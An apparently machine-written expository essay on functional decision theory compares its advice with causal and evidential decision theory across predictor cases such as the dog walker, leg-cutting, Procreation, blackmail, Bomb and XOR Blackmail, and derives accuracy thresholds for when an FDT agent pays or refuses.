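In 2020 a commenter on Schwarz's post told a story about a dog walker, which Schwarz tidied up in his reply. On Monday Alice pays Fred the $20 she owes him for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back. She has no power to take the money or to hurt him, but she convinces him that before paying him, she worked out that FDT would tell him to hand over $9 if she later asked for it. She also convinces him that this amused her so much that she paid him in full, and that she would otherwise have given him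 only $10. If Fred follows FDT, he gives her the $9.

The commenter thought Newcomb's problem contained a trick, because the money is a huge gift and anyone who takes both boxes looks like a character in a moral tale who is ruined by greed. They chose the details of their own case to avoid this, so Fred has earned his $20 and owes Alice nothing.

Alice at least gains from Fred's payment, but omnizoid stresses in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that nobody gains when the created person cuts off their legs. Nobody has asked the person to do this, and the person has not promised to. Heighn commented that omnizoid had not specified that the forecast depends on the person's decision procedure, and omnizoid accepted Heighn's fuller statement of the case.

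The person with legs also had no earlier opportunity to act. A reader suggested that omnizoid could make the same objection using the hitchhiker after the car reaches the city, and omnizoid agreed but pointed out that the hitchhiker had an earlier chance to try to act rationally. A CDT agent in the desert would bind itself to pay if it could. A CDT agent in the leg-cutting case can't bind itself before it exists, so it never has a reason to do anything but keep its legs.

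Comparing a life with no life at all raises difficulties. A commenter on Heighn's *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* asked how someone who does not exist could have a utility function that values existing. The case of the sleepers avoids this difficulty because they exist throughout, so never waking would be a loss to them.

### When functional decision theory pays

The hitchhiker calculation generalizes to any predictor with accuracy p that gives a benefit worth B only to agents it predicts will pay a cost c. An agent who does not get the benefit is never asked to pay, and scores 0.

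If the agent's procedure outputs "pay", the predictor foresees this with probability p, and the agent receives B and gives up c. The expected value is p(B − c). If the procedure outputs "refuse", the agent receives the benefit only when the predictor makes a mistake, and then keeps all of it. The expected value is (1 − p)B. An FDT agent pays when

p(B − c) > (1 − p)B

Dividing both sides by pB and rearranging gives

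c/B < 2 − 1/p

The most an FDT agent will give up, as a share of the benefit, therefore depends only on the predictor's accuracy.

| Accuracy | Largest share of the benefit an FDT agent will give up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 88.9% |
| 0.99 | 99.0% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% |

In the leg-cutting case, suppose existing with legs is worth 100, existing without them 60, and not existing 0. The benefit B is then 100 and the cost c is 40.

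| Accuracy | Value of cutting | Value of keeping | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | Cut |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 60 = 36 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | Keep |

The advice changes at an accuracy of 62.5%, where both options are worth 37.5. Below that, when the creator's forecast is little better than a guess, an FDT agent keeps their legs. With the kind of predictor omnizoid has in mind, though, giving them up is worth far more.

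Once the person exists, CDT and EDT both compare 100 with 60 and recommend keeping the legs. The predictor's accuracy does not affect this comparison.

omnizoid draws attention to the people who keep their legs and exist anyway because the predictor made a mistake. Like the few two-boxers who find a full box, such people are rare, but they have everything an FDT agent has and their legs as well. FDT counts against keeping the legs all the candidates who would have kept them, and whom the creator passed over.

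Fred gains the extra $10 that Alice paid him on Monday and gives up $9, so he returns the $9 if her forecast is more than about 90.9% accurate. At 99% accuracy, the expected value is $10.99 if he returns it and $10.10 if he keeps it, counting the $10 he would have received in any case. If he suspects that she would have paid him in full whatever she predicted, then at 99% accuracy he should return the money only if he gives her story a probability above about 91%.

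The formula's most surprising result is that an FDT agent can give up more than they still have to gain. At an accuracy of 99.9%, a sleeper who follows FDT will give up almost the whole value of having woken, even though they have already enjoyed much of it by the time they must act, thirty years later. Suppose that waking is worth 100 over a lifetime, of which 70 lies in the first thirty years, and that losing the leg reduces that by 50. The sleeper's remaining years are worth 30 with the leg and −20 without it, so after the amputation they would be better off asleep again. If the agent's goals count their life as a whole, FDT still recommends cutting, because a very high chance of a life worth 50 is better than a very small chance of one worth 100. The hitchhiker's $1,000 is trivial next to the years ahead of them, which may be another reason why paying the driver seems so reasonable.

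The formula assumes that the predictor recognises payers and refusers equally well. More generally, if the predictor gives the benefit to a share a of payers and a share b of refusers, an FDT agent pays when c/B < 1 − b/a. Suppose a soft-hearted driver rescues 99% of payers and half of refusers. An FDT agent would pay this driver at most about 49.5% of the value of rescue, compared with about 99% for a driver who rescues 99% of payers and 1% of refusers.

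A commenter on omnizoid's post suggested that the dispute is really about what agents care about. In these cases, an FDT agent makes itself worse off so that other versions of it do better, as if it valued them all equally, while a CDT agent cares only about the version it finds itself to be. Wei Dai thought this was a fair point that helped explain why people find his updateless decision theory counterintuitive, but he denied that it made the dispute merely verbal. Heighn objected that an agent's values come from its utility function, not from FDT. An FDT agent in the twin case cooperates without caring about her twin.

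Heighn's reply works better for the twin case than for the leg-cutting case, because the agent who cooperates with her twin expects to receive the million herself, while the person who cuts off their legs gains nothing they did not already have. Dai also observed that an updateless agent's utility function cannot change with what the agent observes, but he thought that people do seem to have goals tied to whoever they find themselves to be. Someone who finds that they exist and then cares only about how things go for them from then on does not have the kind of goals his theory needs.

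### Punishing the people who would refuse

A predictor can also make a late demand by causing harm. Suppose an arsonist forecasts which farmers would send him money if he asked for it. He burns down the barns of those he expects to refuse, and then writes to every farmer asking for a payment of c. Losing a barn costs H. If the forecast concerns what a farmer would do on getting the letter, the expected values are:

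- Pay: −c − (1 − p)H
- Refuse: −pH

An FDT agent pays when

c < (2p − 1)H

Suppose the barn is worth 100 and the payment is 40. If the predictor is 99% accurate, paying scores −41 and refusing scores −99, so the FDT farmer pays. At 60% accuracy, paying scores −80 and refusing scores −60, so the farmer refuses. The advice switches from refusing to paying at 70%, compared with 62.5% in the leg-cutting case, although both cases have a cost of 40 and 100 at stake.

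The required accuracy is higher because the arsonist asks everyone for money, including farmers whose barns he burned by mistake. A hitchhiker whom the driver wrongly takes for a liar dies but is never asked for the $1,000. If the arsonist wrote only to farmers whose barns were still standing, and predicted their response to that letter, the limit would be c < (2 − 1/p)H, the same as for a benefit of size H.

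EDT's recommendation depends on whether the farmer has looked at the barn. If the letter arrives before the farmer looks, an EDT agent pays for the same reason that they take one box in Newcomb's problem, since paying is evidence that the barn is still there. A farmer who has already looked gets no such evidence, so EDT joins CDT in recommending refusal. Looking makes no difference to an FDT agent if the arsonist burned the barns of everyone he did not expect to pay regardless of what they found. The best policy is then to pay whenever the sum is below the limit, even after seeing that the barn has burned down.

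The arsonist doesn't need to enforce anything. An ordinary extortionist must be able to carry out a threat after the victim refuses, but the arsonist has finished his burning before he writes any letters. He could even be dead, with a solicitor posting the letters for him. In Bomb, a case of MacAskill's that critics often cite against FDT, the predictor died long ago. The predictor also doesn't have to want the payment, or to have planned to ask for it. The commenter who invented Alice and Fred noted that Alice might not have thought of asking for the $9 until later. The case still works because her generosity on Monday depended on what FDT would tell Fred to do.

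FDT can therefore require an agent to pay for something they have already received, even when nobody demands payment. The agent only has to know that a prediction of their payment determined what they received. In the leg-cutting case, FDT's advice would be the same even if the creator lost interest in people as soon as it had made them.

### Procreation

Schwarz devised a case with no predictor in which the agent has already received the benefit. A man is wondering whether to have children. He is certain that they would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children.

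The father takes the place of the predictor. He gave his son the benefit of existing, and FDT requires the son to accept misery because it would have given his father the same advice. Schwarz uses the case to show that FDT's verdicts depend on more than the effects of an agent's own dispositions. The son's disposition had no influence on his father, so the verdict depends on what would happen if FDT's advice to everyone who follows it were different.

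In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn values a childless life at $1,000,000 and a life with children at $100,000, and assumes a 99% chance that the father made the same choice as the son. For an FDT agent, having children is worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 and having none is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so it has children. A CDT agent takes the father's choice as settled, compares $100,000 with $1,000,000, and has no children. Having children costs the son $900,000, which is 90% of the value of a childless life. The ratio of cost to benefit is the same in Fred's case, so FDT's advice would again change at an accuracy of about 90.9%.

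Schwarz says that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this case. Heighn agrees but calls the comparison unfair. Because Schwarz stipulates that the father followed FDT, the son's existence depends on what FDT recommends, not CDT, so the two kinds of agent in effect face different problems with different probabilities. Heighn reverses the case by supposing that the father followed CDT. An FDT agent can then remain childless and live happily, while a CDT agent also remains childless and so, in Heighn's view, never exists.

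For a fair test, Heighn proposes a version called Procreation*, in which the father followed the same decision theory as the son. FDT agents have children and live miserably. CDT agents have no children, and almost none of them exist. Heighn concludes that FDT wins, since a miserable life is better than none.

omnizoid was not persuaded. An FDT agent could do better, omnizoid wrote, by following CDT and remaining childless. Heighn answered that the man was choosing whether to have children, not which theory to follow.

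Heighn has a good reply to the claim that FDT agents do worse. In Schwarz's version, a son who follows CDT has the same father as a son who follows FDT, and is just as likely to exist. In the leg-cutting case, however, a person whose procedure would keep the legs is much less likely to be created. Procreation* restores this link between procedure and existence by having father and son follow the same theory. The objection to FDT's advice remains, because a son who exists in Procreation* can still choose between a happy life and a miserable one, and FDT still recommends the miserable one.

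A commenter on *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objected, as omnizoid did, that the agent already exists. The commenter thought FDT could beat CDT here only if the son should care how many branches of reality contain him, which seemed to be a question about his preferences. Heighn replied that the son's procedure runs once if it outputs "no children", in the father, and twice if it outputs "children", in the father and then in the son. Heighn added that a son who takes his own existence as given has little left to decide, because his father must have had children and so he will too. That follows only if father and son are certain to choose alike, but Heighn's own calculations use 99%, so a son who exists can still remain childless.

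Other readers argued that the case is impossible. In January 2019 a commenter on Schwarz's post asked why the father had children if they made him miserable. Presumably the father reasoned that his own father had faced the same choice, and the grandfather reasoned likewise. The chain must begin with an ancestor whose existence did not depend on a father who followed FDT. That ancestor had no reason to accept misery, so he had no children, and none of his supposed descendants exist. The commenter concluded that no FDT agent could face the problem.

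Schwarz answered that he had meant all his cases to be probabilistic. The father only probably chose as the son does, so an agent can exist and remain childless. He added that in Procreation he could not find even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. The commenter had anticipated the first point and argued that FDT still does better in a probabilistic version because it makes the agent more likely to exist. This argument holds in Procreation*, but not in the case Schwarz described, where sons who follow CDT are just as likely to exist.

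Another commenter, James, made a similar objection in 2022. He argued that the father would have chosen not to have children, because his own existence did not depend on the choice in the way that the son's does. Schwarz replied that the son only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. This also weakens the regress argument, which works only if the first ancestor knows that he is the first. An FDT agent decides based on their beliefs about the situation, which may be wrong. If the first man mistakenly believed that his father had faced the same choice, following FDT would lead him to have children, and the line would begin.

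The link between father and son is a more serious weakness in the case. A commenter on Heighn's first debate post doubted that there was much of a link, since the father never simulated the son and may have made a mistake. A father and son who follow the same theory will usually apply it to different beliefs, goals and observations. A defender of FDT could therefore say that the father's choice depends too weakly on the son's for FDT to recommend having children. With Heighn's values, FDT would recommend it only if supposing "children" instead of "no children" made a very large difference to the probability that the son exists. Schwarz told James that he was willing to be corrected about what FDT recommends, but that he would need to see someone apply the theory properly. Nobody can yet do that for Procreation, because there is no agreed way to work out how one person's choice depends on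 another's.

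## Refusing a threat and suffering the harm

The arsonist in the farm case burned the barns of people he expected to refuse him, whereas a blackmailer usually has reason to approach only people who are likely to pay. Schwarz illustrates this with Donald, who has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who has found out. If Stormy demands hush money and Donald exposes her instead, his indiscretion and her blackmail become public, and both of them suffer. Stormy gains from the threat only if Donald gives in, so she would leave him alone if she knew that he would expose her even though doing so would hurt him.

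An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) refuses to pay even after a threat has arrived, because blackmailers who can predict a refusal have less reason to make the threat. But blackmailers sometimes wrongly predict that an FDT agent will pay. The agent still refuses, and suffers a harm that a small payment would have prevented.

### One dollar or ruin

In Schwarz's main blackmail case, the victim must either make a single payment of $1 or face ruin when an indiscretion becomes public. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again.

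Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. An FDT agent refuses because a blackmailer would probably not have approached someone who refuses, and Schwarz asks how that can matter to a person who already faces the demand. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes. He admits that this is not much of an objection on its own. Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational, and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

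omnizoid's version puts a figure on the blackmailer's reliability. Every year a blackmailer threatens one person, and there is one chance in a googol (10^100) that he threatens somebody who would not give in. The price is again $1, and the harm is that the whole world learns the victim's most embarrassing secrets. Heighn values that harm at $1,000,000 and defends refusing. If the victim's procedure outputs "refuse", the victim has one chance in a googol of losing $1,000,000. If it outputs "pay", the victim is almost certain to lose $1. To the reply that the threat has already arrived, Heighn answers that the decision first takes place in the blackmailer's brain, when he predicts what the victim will do.

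Heighn also notes that omnizoid's wording could describe a blackmailer who makes no forecast and threatens people indiscriminately, with almost everyone happening to pay. Very few victims would then be refusers, but a refuser would be as likely to be threatened as anyone else, so an FDT agent would pay the dollar. The agent's decision depends on how likely a refuser is to be threatened, which can't be determined from the share of refusers among the victims.

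### How accurate the blackmailer must be

Suppose the blackmailer's forecasts are correct with probability p, the demand is c, and the harm is H. He threatens only people he expects to pay, and everyone else hears nothing and loses nothing. A payer therefore loses c whenever the forecast is right, and a refuser loses H whenever it is wrong:

- Pay: −pc
- Refuse: −(1 − p)H

An FDT agent refuses when (1 − p)H is less than pc, which rearranges to

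H/c < p/(1 − p)

CDT and EDT agents who have received the threat pay whenever c is less than H, and the blackmailer's accuracy makes no difference to them. An FDT agent will pay at most H(1 − p)/p. For a harm of $1,000,000, the limits are:

| Blackmailer's accuracy | Most an FDT agent will pay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | $333,333 |
| 0.9 | $111,111 |
| 0.99 | $10,101 |
| 0.999 | $1,001 |
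| 0.999999 | $1 |

At an accuracy of 0.5, the forecast is no better than chance, and an FDT agent pays as readily as any other agent. As accuracy rises, the most an FDT agent will pay in response to a threat falls, while the most it will pay on a late demand rises.

In Schwarz's case, if ruin is as bad for the victim as losing $1,000,000, then H/c is 1,000,000. With a blackmailer who is 99% accurate, p/(1 − p) is only 99, so an FDT agent pays. The expected cost of paying is 99 cents, compared with $10,000 for refusing. The agent refuses only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million predictions.

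Schwarz gives no figures for the blackmailer's reliability, and many people would call a blackmailer extremely reliable if he made one mistake in a thousand. An FDT agent would pay that blackmailer, so Schwarz's objection would not apply. A critic can stipulate a better predictor, as omnizoid does, and the agent then refuses as Schwarz says. But a critic who lowers the price to make refusing look absurd has to lower the blackmailer's error rate in the same proportion. If the demand were $20,000, an FDT agent would refuse even if the blackmailer were only 99% accurate, and a victim threatened by mistake would lose fifty times the amount demanded.

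The blackmailer may also be better at recognising payers than refusers. If he threatens a fraction *a* of payers and a fraction *b* of refusers, an FDT agent refuses when *H*/*c* < *a*/*b*. omnizoid's blackmailer threatens one person a year, so *a* and *b* are both tiny, but this does not affect FDT's advice because only their ratio matters.

The value of b should also reflect doubts about the blackmailer's methods. Suppose that, before any letter came, the agent thought there was one chance in 100,000 that this blackmailer threatens everybody. Then b is at least 1/100,000 and a/b is at most 100,000, so an FDT agent pays $1 to avoid a ruin that would cost $1,000,000. Someone who knew they would refuse but received a letter anyway would ordinarily conclude that the blackmailer probably threatens everybody, because that is much more likely than a mistake by a nearly infallible predictor. An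 FDT agent can believe this too, but it weighs its options by the odds from before the letter came.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Some victims of ordinary blackmail refuse to pay because they hope the blackmailer will back down. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case, taken from an earlier paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, in which the blackmailer cannot back down once she has made the threat. She has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and she has written a program that will publish it on the internet, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, it automatically sends the agent a letter, and only the agent can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She is a perfect predictor and does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving the letter.

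CDT and EDT agents who receive the letter pay, since they must now lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. They would also have paid for a chance to commit in advance to refusing, because the blackmailer would then not have started the program. An FDT agent refuses without any such commitment. If its procedure output "pay", the blackmailer would start the program and the agent would lose $1,000. Because its procedure outputs "refuse" and she predicts this perfectly, she never starts the program, so no FDT agent receives the letter or loses any money.

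Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the blackmailer threatens every payer but also, with probability 0.0009, wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. Paying therefore costs $1,000 for certain, and refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 in expectation. An FDT agent refuses, even after receiving the letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. It would pay if her error rate were above 0.1%. The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent pays, but refusing would then cost only $110 in expectation, so Yudkowsky and Soares presumably meant 0.11%.

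Refusing has a small advantage at an error rate of 0.0009, and the benefit is spread very unevenly. Suppose this blackmailer considers a million payers and a million refusers. Every payer receives the letter and loses $1,000, for a total of $1 billion. Of the refusers, 999,100 never hear from her and 900 lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of $900 million. Refusers are on average $100 better off than payers, but each of the 900 could have saved $999,000 by paying. People may be reluctant to accept this trade partly because they are thinking of real money, since losing $1,000,000 would hurt most people more than a thousand times as much as losing $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to stand for value itself, so the larger loss in their case is exactly a thousand times as bad.

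According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent who receives the letter would not wish that it could follow CDT for a day. To evaluate the switch, the agent supposes that its procedure is one that changes to CDT on receiving blackmail. The blackmailer would have predicted that too, so such an agent would receive the letter every time. FDT is therefore consistent in this case, since an agent that follows it has no wish to abandon it. But the agent reaches this conclusion by the same kind of supposition that led it to refuse, so anyone who rejects that kind of supposition will not be persuaded.

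### Bomb

MacAskill's case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* replaces ruin with death. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and an agent who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict which box the agent would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing in Left if she predicted Left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

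The agent is the only person left in the universe and has a happy life. They know they will never meet another agent and that nobody will have predicted any of their later choices. As in Schwarz's case, there is nobody to impress by refusing to pay.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and take Right. An FDT agent takes Left because, if its procedure outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly did too, in which case there is no bomb and the agent saves $100. MacAskill finds this recommendation much harder to believe than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. He also argues that it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option yields should take the one that yields the most.

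The threshold for refusing a threat applies here with $100 as the price and death as the harm. A trillion trillion is 10^24, so p/(1 − p) is about 10^24, and an FDT agent takes Left only if

value of avoiding death < $100 × 10^24 = $10^26

Heighn accepts this limit, puts it at $100 trillion trillion, and thinks taking Left is correct for anyone who values their life at less. The world economy, which now produces about $100 trillion a year, would take roughly a trillion years to produce that much. Someone who thought no finite sum could justify any risk of death would take Right under FDT. But that person would also have to refuse to cross a quiet road to collect $100, and hardly anyone would refuse that.

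Because the error rate is so extreme, a small doubt about the predictor can also reverse the advice. Suppose the agent values avoiding death at $10 million. If the agent thinks there is even a 1 in 10,000 chance that the bomb would be in Left whatever they were disposed to do, then choosing Left costs at least $1,000 in expectation, and an FDT agent takes Right. One commenter on MacAskill's essay thought it more probable that the agent is misinformed about the predictor than that the predictor made such a rare mistake, and advised taking Right. A commenter on Heighn's post suggested that the note was probably a lie, but this would help less, because the box is open and the agent can see the bomb. Another commenter replied that such doubts would be reasonable in practice but that the example is hypothetical. MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no doubts, but readers must then imagine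 being surer of the predictor than they have ever been of anything, so their reactions to the case may be a poor guide.

### What the predictor simulated

MacAskill specifies that the predictor ran a simulation but doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* pointed out that FDT's advice depends on what that agent saw.

Suppose the simulated agent saw that Left was empty. Left is free and Right costs $100, so any sensible agent would take Left, and the predictor should have left no bomb. If the real agent finds one, the predictor has made her one mistake in a trillion trillion. But her prediction depended on what the agent does on seeing an empty box, not on what the agent does on seeing a bomb. An FDT agent who sees the bomb therefore pays the $100 and lives, just as CDT and EDT agents do.

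If the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left, the forecast does depend on how the agent responds to a bomb, and an FDT agent takes Left. The commenter thought a selfish person could still have a reason to take Right, because a person who sees the bomb cannot tell whether they are real or simulated. Taking Left kills them if they are real, and if they are simulated, the choice makes no difference to them because the simulation ends as soon as they choose. This argument assumes that the simulated agent is conscious, and another commenter objected that the predictor might forecast accurately without a simulation detailed enough to be conscious. An agent who saw the bomb would then know they were real, which would give a selfish person an even clearer reason to take Right. An FDT agent would still take Left if the forecast depended on its response to a bomb.

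The note creates a further difficulty because it reports the forecast, so the predictor can be sure it is true only if she writes it after making the forecast. But if she runs the simulation before the note exists, she learns what the agent does without one. If she instead writes the note first and shows it to the simulated agent, she chooses its wording before she knows what she will predict, so a real agent who finds the note learns nothing from it about the bomb.

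For the note to be informative and the forecast to be relevant, the predictor has to predict what an agent would do on finding the bomb and the note, even if that agent will never find a bomb. She leaves both if the agent would take Right and neither if the agent would take Left. Like a blackmailer, this predictor creates the bad situation only for agents she expects to pay to escape it, and one could retell the case as a story about ransomware.

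An observation by a commenter on Heighn's post makes this kind of predictor important for judging CDT as well. A CDT agent takes Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. If the predictor only has to forecast which box the agent ends up taking, either forecast will be correct. If she predicts Left, she leaves Left empty and the agent takes it. If she predicts Right, she puts the bomb in Left and the agent takes Right. A kind predictor would leave Left empty, and the CDT agent would survive and keep the $100. An FDT agent facing this predictor could adopt the same policy and do equally well.

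CDT agents reliably lose $100 only if the predictor plants the bomb for everyone who would respond to it by taking Right. MacAskill could specify such a predictor, and an FDT agent would then take the bomb. His essay doesn't clearly specify one, which is probably why readers who agree about FDT sometimes disagree about its advice in Bomb.

### XOR Blackmail

In another blackmail case, CDT and FDT agents both refuse and only EDT agents pay. Soares and Levinstein call it XOR Blackmail, after the computing term for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, and she does not know whether it is true. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these statements is true:

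- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule, and the agent knows that it is true. If the predictor is infallible, there are four possibilities:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | Letter arrives, agent loses $1,000 | No letter, agent loses $1,000,000 |
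| Agent would refuse | No letter, agent loses nothing | Letter arrives, agent loses $1,000,000 |

An EDT agent who receives the letter considers only the two cases in which it arrives. If she learned she was going to pay, she would know that her house was free of termites and that she had lost only $1,000. If she learned she was going to refuse, she would know she had lost $1,000,000. So she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any competent predictor can extract money from EDT agents by sending them carefully constructed good news.

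A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot affect whether her house has termites, and it would leave her $1,000 poorer either way.

An FDT agent refuses for a different reason. The output of her decision procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites, so she compares the entire "pay" row with the entire "refuse" row. If the chance of termites was 1% before the letter came, a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $10,000. Paying therefore adds $990 to her expected cost and only changes when the letter arrives. Soares and Levinstein put the loss from paying when there are termites at $1,001,000, but this includes a $1,000 payment she would never make, because no letter would come. Correcting the figure does not change her choice, since paying is still no better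 if there are termites and $1,000 worse if there are not.

Both agents refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has termites and received the letter. The CDT agent thinks she would still have received it and would have lost another $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor would then have been wrong, although the case stipulates that he never is. The FDT agent thinks no letter would have come.

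The result holds even if the predictor is fallible. Suppose he forecasts the agent's response with 99% accuracy and the chance of termites is again 1%. For an EDT agent who holds the letter, the chance of termites is about 0.01% given that she pays and 50% given that she refuses. Her expected losses are about $1,102 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses, so she pays. An FDT agent refuses at any level of accuracy, with no threshold like the one for ordinary blackmail, because in this case refusing never exposes her to a harm that paying would have prevented.

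Some defenders of EDT have a reply to the smoking lesion that does not work in XOR Blackmail. They say that someone who knows how strongly they want to smoke already has whatever evidence the desire gives about the lesion, so smoking gives them no further evidence. In XOR Blackmail, an agent who knows her own mind perfectly still gets evidence about the termites from her response to the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she can avoid paying only if she is already certain that she will refuse, since EDT cannot evaluate an act with a probability of zero.

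Among agents who receive the letter from an infallible predictor, EDT agents lose $1,000 each, while CDT and FDT agents lose $1,000,000 each. Defenders of CDT can dismiss this comparison because refusing to pay does not cause termites. In Schwarz's case and in Bomb, however, the agent's refusal does cause the harm, so defenders of CDT can still object that an FDT agent brings ruin or death on itself.

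## Why the theory refuses some extortion and pays other extortion

Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents "resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas" and avoid giving anyone an incentive to extort them. Their critics describe FDT agents who hand back part of their wages, or cut off their own legs, because somebody once forecast that they would. Both descriptions are accurate, because an FDT agent's choice depends on the predictor's rule for helping or harming it based on the forecast, and the two sides use examples with different rules.

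### The same demand under two rules

Suppose an extortioner wants 100 from a farmer whose barn is worth 1,000, and can forecast with 99% accuracy whether the farmer would pay on getting his letter. He might write only to farmers he expects to pay, and burn the barn of anyone who then refuses. Or he might burn the barns of farmers he expects to refuse, and then write to everybody. The formulas from the earlier cases give these expected values:

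| | Writes only to forecast payers, burns after a refusal | Burns forecast refusers' barns, then writes to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −0.99 × 100 = −99 | −100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −110 |
| Refuse | −0.01 × 1,000 = −10 | −0.99 × 1,000 = −990 |
| An FDT farmer | Refuses | Pays |
| A CDT farmer | Pays | Refuses |

The sum, the barn and the accuracy of the forecast are the same in both columns. In the threat case, a forecast of payment leads to the threat, so it is better to be someone who refuses. When the burning comes before the demand, a forecast of refusal leads to the burning, so it is better to be someone who pays.

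A CDT farmer does the opposite in each column. An extortioner who knew his victims' decision theories could make money from either kind of farmer. He could threaten CDT farmers for anything up to 1,000, and he could burn first and then demand payment from FDT farmers, who would pay up to (2 × 0.99 − 1) × 1,000 = 980. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that FDT agents are poor targets for threats, but these agents are good targets for someone who can predict them and act before asking, though far fewer people can do that than can send a threat.

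### Where the rule comes from

These sums take the extortioner's rule as given. Suppose the rule is fixed because a dead arsonist left a machine that forecasts, burns and collects regardless of how farmers respond. No policy could have stopped the machine, and −110 is the best score a farmer can get.

Suppose instead that a living arsonist is deciding whether to adopt the rule, and that the effort and risk of each fire are worth −50 to him. He expects to gain 100 − 0.01 × 50 = 99.5 from a farmer who would pay, and to lose 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 on one who would refuse. If he foresees refusal, he does better to stay at home. The farmer then gets −110 by paying and 0 by refusing, so an FDT farmer refuses.

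*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes a blackmailer with the same kind of motive. He is a predictor who demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret. Making the threat has a small downside for him, so he would not have made it unless he predicted that the victim would pay. A commitment to refuse would therefore protect the victim. If threats had no downside for the predictor, he would have no reason to leave refusers alone.

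A farmer may not know which kind of arsonist he faces. Let s be the probability that the arsonist would have stayed at home if he had foreseen refusal. Paying scores −110 either way, and refusing scores −990 × (1 − s), so an FDT farmer refuses only if s is above 8/9 (about 89%). A farmer who even moderately suspects that the arsonist's rule is fixed should therefore pay here.

The arsonist might also choose a single rule for a whole county instead of deciding farm by farm. If 999 neighbours will pay for reasons that have nothing to do with this farmer's decision procedure, one refusal will not deter the arsonist, and refusing scores −990 again. Joint refusal does deter the arsonist if the neighbours all run the farmer's procedure. The farmer therefore needs to know which neighbours count as running it, and FDT's defenders have no agreed test for that.

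FDT as published does not settle which description is right, because the agent must supply its own graph of what depends on what. One farmer may draw an arrow from his procedure's output to the forecast and another from the forecast to the barn. A second farmer may add an arrow from the output to the arsonist's choice of rule. Under the same formula, the first farmer should pay and the second should refuse. In Mechanical Blackmail, Yudkowsky and Soares give the blackmailer a motive for sparing refusers, but they take the resulting rule as given in their calculation.

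A correspondent made a related point to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), the correspondent suggests that game theorists would get predictor problems right if the problems were specified more fully. On this view, people's decision theories are sound, and FDT shows how to write down a problem that contains a good predictor. The dispute over the farmer would then be mostly about what the problem's description should include.

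A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a defence of FDT against Bentham's Bulldog, gives an example of how much this can matter. In a small Newcomb problem with stakes of $1 and $1,000, an FDT agent who considers only that problem takes one box. Now suppose a second predictor simulates agents in the small problem and pays $1 billion to those who take both boxes there. An agent who cares equally about the two scenarios, and cannot tell whether it is in the simulation, should take both. The commenter concludes that FDT can't give an answer until someone specifies which problems to consider and how much weight to give each; in the farmer's case, s is one of these weights.

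### Predictors as players

The inventor of pragmatic FDT, the version that falls back on CDT where the agent finds no usable link to a prediction, argues that many predictors are strategic. An ordinary Newcomb predictor forecasts what the agent will do in the situation the agent actually faces. The predictors in the hitchhiker and transparent-box cases forecast what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, and act on that forecast. The inventor argues that such a predictor is another player in a game, and that one can always describe it as maximising some utility of its own.

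Macé, who writes on bargaining theory, similarly describes a perfect predictor as a player who observes the agent's action and makes the best response to it. Game theorists call this player a Stackelberg follower and the agent the leader. A commitment that hurts the leader to keep can still benefit it overall, because the follower adapts to the commitment.

Bomb then becomes a ransomware case. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it loses the data, and the extortionist has wasted a hack and attracted police attention and bad publicity. He therefore predicts the company's response and attacks only if he expects payment. Paying corresponds to taking the Right box, and the encrypted data corresponds to the bomb in Left. A company that would refuse loses its data only in the one case in a trillion trillion when he predicts wrongly,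 and the same policy protects it in all the others. The inventor says that the harm a refusal does to the extortionist is the only addition to MacAskill's case.

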